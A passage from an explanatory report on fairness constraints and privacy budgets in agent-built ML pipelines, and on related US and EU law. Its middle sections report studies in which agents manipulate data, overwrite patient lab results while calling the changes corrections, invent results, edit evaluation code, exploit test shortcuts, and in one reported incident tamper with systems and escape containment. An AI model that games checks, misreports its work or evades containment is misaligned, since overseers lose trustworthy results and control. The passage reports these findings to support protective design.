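*FairAgent* gives its language model much less freedom than that. It is a web application for people without expertise in fairness. The user uploads a dataset, chooses which language model to use and sets a disparity threshold. Statistical routines then summarise the data, including the missing values in each demographic group. The language model uses this summary and the meaning of the columns to recommend which column to predict and which attributes to treat as sensitive. The system also suggests a fairness metric and a mitigation technique. The user can override any of these choices.

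The system then prepares the data. It can fill a missing value with the average for the person's own demographic group, rather than giving members of group B the overall average income. However, the filled-in value may reveal the person's group, even if the group column is later deleted. Next, the system trains ordinary models, such as logistic regression, and keeps the best as a baseline. Finally, it trains a model with the chosen mitigation technique, tunes the hyperparameters to meet the threshold with as little loss of accuracy as possible, and shows the user how the result compares with the baseline.

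The developers tested FairAgent on Adult and on the records of about 27,000 law students, where the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. They set the threshold at 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.01, and combined five language models with two training methods and two fairness metrics. All 40 disparities were within the tolerance, between 0.04 and 0.06, but 23 were above 0.05. FairAgent aims for a disparity close to the threshold, on either side, so a lender with a strict limit of 0.05 should enter a lower number, such as 0.04.

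Accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.85 on Adult and about 0.90 on the law-school data, except for one law-school model at 0.725. That model came from a run with Gemini 2.0, while the other four language models gave about 0.90 with the same training method and metric. The paper reports one result per combination, so the low figure could be due to chance. Its results tables omit the baseline models, and it does not state whether the disparities were measured on data held out from tuning.

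Other recent systems also limit what the language model does. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), statistical methods estimate the causal effects and the language model explains them to the user. In *LLM-AutoDP* (2026), agents choose how to process training data without access to the raw records. The "DP" stands for data processing, not differential privacy, which the paper leaves to future work.

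### Agents asked to build fair models

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, had two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, write whole pipelines to detect malignant skin lesions in photographs. They measured quality by AUC, the probability that a model scores a malignant lesion above a benign one, and fairness by the gap between the highest and lowest AUC across skin tones. They wrote four increasingly detailed instructions, ran each agent seven times on each one, and read the resulting code to see what the agents had done about fairness.

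| Instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of fairness | Never read the skin-tone column | About half the pipelines used skin tone as an input |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | Never read the skin-tone column | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted by diagnosis |
| Keep the AUC gap minimal | 3 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reported AUC by group |
| The same, with suggested techniques | 7 of 7 measured the gap and tried to reduce it | 2 of 7 reweighted by skin tone |

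More detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the models fairer. The AUC for the darkest skin tones was often close to chance, and reweighting could not fix that. Every pipeline scored at least 10 points below a panel of three dermatologists, and pipelines written by experts were more accurate and fairer. Before the researchers fixed a bug, some AIDE runs produced no working pipeline but still generated reports with invented results.

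These failures seem to come mostly from a lack of skill, and newer models might do better than the 2025 models behind these agents. But agents of this type rank candidates by predictive performance, so a request for fairness in the instruction has no effect on the score. It would be safer to include the disparity in the score or test it against a threshold, as a conventional search does.

Agents can also ignore a simple ban on a feature. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write pipelines for seven tasks, such as credit scoring, and let them choose the inputs. On average, sensitive attributes such as race and sex appeared in about 88% of cases. The models could leave columns out, since Llama 3.3 70B used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. Asking for unbiased code did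 not help, and the models still used sensitive attributes at a high rate when explicitly told not to.

A lender can enforce the ban by deleting the column before the agent sees the data, although proxies such as postcode would remain. The researchers measured only which inputs the code used and did not train the models, so the results do not show whether the models' decisions would have been unfair.

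Direct evidence on fairness is therefore limited, and there is even less on privacy budgets, since none of the experiments in this section required an agent to train a model within a given ε. *DPrivBench* (2026) tests language models on a related skill, judging whether an algorithm meets a claimed differential-privacy guarantee.

Privacy studies have also examined what agents disclose during other kinds of work. In a simulated social network, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, found privacy violations in 45% of cases across OpenAI models, and the rate stayed above 37% even with explicit privacy instructions. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents breached broad provisions of European data-protection law more often than provisions on specific kinds of sensitive data. Both results are reasons for caution, but neither study measures what a trained model reveals about the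 people in its training data.

### When a performance target conflicts with a rule

There is more evidence on whether agents follow rules in general. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help to reach a target. Each task had two versions, one that required the model to reach the target and one that only encouraged it to. Four language models judged whether each violation was intentional. The violation rate was zero for Claude Opus 4.7, 21% for GPT-5.5, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for Grok 4.20.

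In two of the tasks, the agent had to analyse experimental data, check the results against statistical thresholds and write a report. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Each figure comes from at most 24 runs, but the difference is large for two such similar tasks. An agent that behaves well in one test may therefore behave badly when the same work has a different purpose.

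An agent can also defeat a check by changing the data being checked. In another task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. One model, MiniMax M2.7, overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes data quality corrections. An agent building a loan model could similarly alter group B's records until the disparity disappeared, and an unmodified fairness check would then pass the model.

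Agents may also treat a rule differently depending on where they find it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on 97 workplace tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared in either the user's instruction or an internal document. In half of these runs, the software also told the agent to keep going until it finished. The table shows violation rates for all tasks and for those about data leakage, such as sending out the records of study participants who had withdrawn consent.

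| Where the rule was | All tasks | All tasks, told to keep going | Data leakage | Data leakage, told to keep going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% | 13.7% | 17.9% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% | 42.9% | 46.1% |

In 98% of the runs where agents were told to keep going and broke a documented rule, they had opened the relevant section before using any work tool, so they had rarely missed the rule. The models also differed widely. On the data-leakage tasks in the last cell of the table, five models broke the rule at least 89% of the time and three never did. A lender should therefore test the specific model it plans to use and state the fairness limit in the instruction as well as in its compliance manual.

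Agents have also interfered with real evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that spent days in July 2026 trying to trick a scorer into accepting cheats. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents also tampered with the company's systems on July 19. OpenAI's account, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), includes changes to evaluation settings.

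### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The natural response is to keep the constraint check and the test data where the agent cannot change them. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* on three machine-learning tasks, including credit risk. They first ran scripted attacks that tried both to rewrite the evaluation code and to read the test data during training.

| What was protected | Rewriting the evaluation | Reading the test data |
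|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Evaluation code | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Test data | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Each outcome was the same in all 120 runs with each of two language models, so a lender needs both protections. Atinafu and Cohen also told some agents only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Protecting the evaluation code stopped the tampering from affecting the score but made the median running time 25% to 31% longer. The 50% rate is a poor guide to current agents because the language models were small and any edit to the evaluation code counted as an attempt.

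The check should use its own copy of the records and take only the finished model from the agent. Otherwise, the agent could falsify the data, as in the clinical-trial task. The check must also run the model in isolation, since the agent wrote the model's code.

Even a protected check can give the wrong answer if the data contains a shortcut. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three artificial prediction tasks and an evaluator they could not edit. In one task, several records came from the same source, such as one person, and the outcome was

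y = β · x + b + noise

Here x is the record's features, β is their weights, and b is a fixed amount for each source that the features cannot predict. The same sources appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could estimate b from a source's earlier outcomes. This gave high test scores but was useless for new sources. Agents used this shortcut in 82.5% of runs on this task, and used some shortcut in 57.1% of runs across all three tasks. A written warning against such methods reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

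In lending, this could happen if the same borrowers appear in both the training and the validation data. A model that looks up their repayment history would be almost perfect for both groups, so it would also pass equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it might still treat new applicants very unequally. If the lender notices the overlap, it can prevent this by putting all of a borrower's records on the same side of the split.

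The safety test that Thomas and colleagues designed also works for agents, provided that the agent never sees the safety data. Repeated attempts weaken the test, and software may prompt an agent to keep trying until a model passes. The test should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the agent should not be able to reset the count.

A privacy budget needs similar protection. The agent should see only noisy scores, which a separate program counts against the budget, and not customers' records or exact scores calculated from them. If the total budget is ε = 2, with 1 reserved for the final training run and 0.1 used by each score, the basic composition rule allows the agent ten scores. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes another option, in which the agent freely queries artificial data generated with differential privacy. This removes the limit on the number of scores,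 but the artificial data may represent small groups poorly, so the lender would still need to check disparity on real records.

These safeguards don't help if the lender protects the wrong check, such as a demographic-parity test that M5 can pass by rejecting everyone. They also depend on the agent staying inside its assigned environment. Atinafu and Cohen did not test escapes from that environment, but Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI's agents escaped theirs in July by exploiting a flaw in the computer that was supposed to contain them.

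## What discrimination and data-protection law fixes in advance

An evaluator that no agent can alter still needs a rule to enforce, and a few legal rules translate directly into fixed limits. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes two duties in US fair-lending law. A lender may not base decisions on a protected characteristic such as race (disparate treatment). It also may not use lending criteria that produce disparities unless business necessity justifies them (disparate impact). Software can enforce the first duty by keeping the race column out of every candidate model's inputs. Enforcing the second requires measurements and a judgement about what the business needs.

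The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. A search that builds a hiring model should therefore exclude post-processing steps that set a separate cut-off for each group, even though Wilms and Heitz found that separate cut-offs can give the best trade-offs.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), the ratio is 0.70. The employer would have had to hire 24 women to reach 0.80.

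Even with a ratio of 0.70, the employer can contest liability by arguing that its selection procedure serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can then try to show that another procedure would serve that need with less disparity. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if it rests on small numbers.

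| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | Weak: one more woman hired would make the rates equal |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.83 | Strong: the gap is almost eight standard errors |

A search with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the first model and accept the second. The result also depends on which outcome the software counts. In the example with 200 men and 100 women, the employer rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, a ratio of 0.89.

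The guidelines cover employment decisions, and the ratio does not account for qualifications. MLJAR and IBM's AutoAI apply the 0.8 threshold by default, even to credit or medical models, without the rest of the legal test.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The last step of a disparate-impact case is about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. If a rejected applicant can produce a credit model that is as accurate as the lender's and has a smaller gap in approval rates, a court can find the lender liable. An automated search for such a model reverses the fairness threshold described earlier, because it sets a minimum accuracy and minimises disparity.

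The result then depends on how much accuracy the law expects a lender to give up, and US regulators have not agreed on that. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that the housing department rejected an "equally effective" standard, while the agencies that supervise credit used either "equally effective" or "approximately equally effective". Under an "equally effective" standard, a lender using M1, the most accurate of the five loan models, could keep it despite its disparity of 0.18, because no other model is as accurate. If the law tolerated one more percentage point of error, M2 would qualify as an alternative, with a disparity of 0.11. A tolerance of two points would also admit M3, with a disparity of 0.048.

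Some lenders already search this way. A few interviewees in *The Fair Lending Model* described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Others searched much less, and several said regulators had never specified how to test for disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that, because of model multiplicity, companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models in housing, employment and credit.

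#### What an audit can prove

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents an audit that can either find a less discriminatory alternative to a lender's model or show that none exists within a given class of models. The audit searches for the linear model with the smallest gap between groups in wrongful refusals. The alternative may not refuse a larger share of people who would repay, or approve a larger share of people who would default, than the lender's model does. The researchers relaxed both limits by half a point when the lender's model was a random forest. The audit uses mixed-integer programming, an exhaustive method that also calculates a lower bound on the gap. If the best model found reaches that bound, no linear model that meets both limits can have a smaller gap on the records used in the audit.

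The 18 audits covered three datasets, two kinds of lender's model and three deployment scenarios. Every audit found a model with a smaller gap, and 14 of the solutions were provably optimal. On separate test data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18.

That count leaves out the business-necessity limits, on which the alternatives did much worse. In all 12 audits on the FICO and German Credit data, the alternative approved a larger share of would-be defaulters in the test data than the lender's model. The table gives percentages for the audits of logistic regression in the standard scenario. The groups are men and women in German Credit, and people with and without a short credit history in FICO.

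| Records | Gap, lender's model | Gap, alternative | Defaulters approved, lender's model | Defaulters approved, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, audit data | 13.9 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| FICO, test data | 10.2 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| German Credit, audit data | 12.3 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 28.8 |
| German Credit, test data | 6.9 | 4.7 | 34.4 | 62.3 |

The FICO alternative looks useful, since it removes most of the gap while approving one more defaulter in a hundred. The German Credit alternative would ruin a lender. The audit fitted it to about 200 records with 56 columns, so it almost certainly overfitted.

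A finding that no alternative exists also has limits, because it applies only to linear models on one dataset with one metric. A different type of model or an extra column might do better. Gillis and colleagues warn that a dishonest lender could choose the metric on which the audit finds no alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test that assumes there is no better alternative unless the data show otherwise. With few records, such a test will often miss an alternative that does exist, so a lender should not present a negative result as proof.

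#### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no definition of such an algorithm can work if it is based only on measured results. In a lending case, a court can usually measure accuracy only on the lender's older records, because repayment takes years to observe, but it can measure disparity on the applicants the model judged. A rule that approved exactly those people in the old records who repaid, and every newer applicant, would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have significantly less disparity. Such projections are more trustworthy for simpler models, but someone still has to judge whether they are reasonable.

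The result also depends on which data the projection uses. Two models may look identical during development, and the lender may pick the one that later shows the larger gap. A claimant with the newer data can then point to the other model, although the lender could not have known that its gap would be smaller. The researchers suggest using only the earlier data to decide whether the lender did wrong, but a court deciding what the lender should do next has reason to use all the data.

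They also examine two defences a lender might raise. One is that less disparity always costs accuracy. Let utility be the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of a false positive. Group 1 has the higher repayment rate. An equally useful rule with no disparity exists whenever the lender's utility is at most

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ · n₂/n₋) · (r₁ − r₂)

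Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates. In the postcode example from the feature-selection section, the two groups have 500 people each and repayment rates of 70% and 40%. With λ = 1, U* is 0.73. The model that uses only postcode has a utility of 0.18, so some rule with equal approval rates does better.

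The lender could not have found this alternative, though. The theorem allows for rules that identify exactly who will repay, but within each group, postcode gives no information about repayment. Every rule that uses only the group and postcode columns and has equal approval rates has zero utility. The theorem refutes a claim that no alternative is possible, but it does not show that a particular lender overlooked one.

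The second defence is that the search takes too much computing. Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a lender with full knowledge of the population could provably get as close to the optimum as it likes, and do so efficiently, so the defence fails if the law requires only a meaningful improvement.

Even a crude search can reduce disparity. The researchers trained 100 random forests on random resamples of the Adult data and kept the one with the least disparity. On test data, this cut the disparity by about one percentage point and slightly raised utility. On German Credit, it produced no reliable reduction. The chosen forest had the smallest test disparity of its 100 only 37% of the time on Adult and about 1% of the time on German Credit. An AutoML log will therefore often contain a rejected candidate that later proves fairer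 than the chosen one, and the researchers advise against punishing firms for that.

#### When a lender can stop searching

Critics of the duty to search for less discriminatory models object that the search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected reduction in disparity from training one more model is no longer worth the cost. Its method calculates an upper bound on that expected reduction, which the lender can show to a court.

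A simplified version shows how the bound works. Suppose a lender decides in advance to train 60 models, each by the same randomised procedure, and the best has a measured disparity of 0.05. If each model had a chance p of having a lower disparity than that, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. With 95% confidence, p is therefore below 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. A better model can reduce the disparity by at most 0.05, so the expected reduction from training one more model is below 0.0025. The published bound is somewhat looser because it lets the lender check after every model and stop at any time. Extending the bound from measured to true disparity requires a further assumption about how much chance lowers the measured disparity of the best models.

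On credit, income and housing data, the actual gains fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. A developer following the bound would typically have trained tens of models more than necessary. These extra models would have added little cost, since Hays and colleagues estimate that training the roughly four million models in their experiments cost about $165. Lenders' own datasets are much larger, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably reduces the variation between models.

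The guarantee covers only repeated draws from one fixed procedure, which can include random search over hyperparameters but not adaptive searches such as FairBO and CAML. It also does not rule out that different features or another algorithm would have helped.

### US disparate-impact rules in December 2026

Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact liability since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order aims to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

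The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. It removes the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977, and states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB argues that the act lacks the wording that supports such claims under other discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. It is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

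The change does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015. State law may also apply. In a compliance blog post, Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact.

On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The office also wants claimants to prove that an equally effective alternative exists, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Under that standard, a claimant could not cite M2 or M3 as an alternative against an employer whose model performed like M1.

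The opinion does not have the force of law, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so workers can still sue. The federal personnel office has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, calling them "unlawful" (OPM, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that a final rule is projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. No final rule had appeared by November, so the four-fifths rule seems to remain in place, with little federal support.

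A lender that drops its disparity threshold now is taking a risk, because borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a later administration could restore the old rule. Even so, fewer lenders may keep searching for less discriminatory models. Black, Bogen and colleagues say that regulators' supervisory power has fostered fair-lending practices, and regulators who reject disparate impact are unlikely to ask for evidence of a search.

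### Why EU law resists a single number

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage matters and whether a less harmful rule would have served the same aim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that the law leaves these questions to judges deliberately. It has no uniform test that software could apply, so automating it may be impossible.

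In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, about 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that considerably fewer women qualified, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule, yet women were 38% more likely than men to be excluded. Neither number would have let an automated search predict how the Court would weigh the duration of the gap or the government's reasons for the rule.

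Wachter and colleagues propose that developers routinely report conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, among people who are alike in relevant respects. This would give judges consistent evidence while leaving the decision to them. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the value judgements behind both fairness metrics and court rulings often go unstated. A lender in the EU can adopt τ = 0.05 as its own policy, but meeting it is not in itself a defence.

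### Sensitive data for bias testing

The law often restricts the group data that a disparity check needs. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or sex outside mortgage lending. Many lenders therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, which can make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size and the estimate is right for 80% of each, whether or not they get a loan. A true gap of 0.08 in approval rates then appears as (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.08 = 0.048. The model therefore passes a check that limits the gap to 0.05, and more validation data would not correct the error.

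Employers may soon have less data too, because the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the workforce reports in which they state the race and sex of their staff. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that employers may still need the same data under some state laws and to defend themselves in court.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other characteristics. Sex and age are not on that list, so a lender can measure disparities by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring and recruitment software, to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. It does not set a maximum permitted disparity. In its original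 form, the article also let these providers use specially protected data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these rules and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its new Article 4a now contains the permission to use sensitive data. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions:

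- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- Technical measures limit any re-use of the data, and security is state of the art.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article also extends the permission to providers and deployers of AI systems that are not high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, European data protection authorities raised concerns about this part of the proposal in January, and the final agreement reinstated the "strict necessity" standard.

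These conditions can become fixed limits on an automated search. The lender could keep the ethnicity column in a restricted file and use it only to measure disparity. The deletion rule is harder to apply, because a lender that wants to recalculate approval rates every month needs the data again. It would have to argue that bias detection continues for as long as the model is in use, or collect new data for each check.

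The duties in Article 10 do not apply yet, but discrimination law and the GDPR already do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council favoured 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring.

### Does any law set a privacy budget?

None of these laws specifies a value of ε. The US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025, but the guidance is voluntary and leaves the choice of ε to the organisation. It recommends also checking other factors, such as the unit of privacy (whose or what data the guarantee covers). If a bank protects each transaction at ε = 1 and a customer has 12 transactions in the data, the basic guarantee for the customer is the weaker ε = 12.

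The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, does not apply to anonymous data. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities named three risks to examine when deciding whether data is anonymous: singling a person out, linking records about them, and inferring facts about them. They judged that differential privacy may avoid all three, depending on how an organisation uses it. Their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, set a test for AI models in December 2024. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

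An organisation can use ε to support that argument, but ε only partly translates into the board's test. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a person's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The board has not said which of these would be insignificant, and its test also covers the extraction of personal details. Any ε offered as evidence should also include the privacy loss from the model search.

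Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to keep census responses confidential but does not mention ε, so the bureau chose the value itself. For the 2020 redistricting data it set a total of 19.61, after consulting users who needed accurate counts for small areas. On its own, that value gives almost no protection against the worst-case attacker in the previous example. The bureau accepted it because the total is divided among a very large number of published statistics, each of which uses only a small part.
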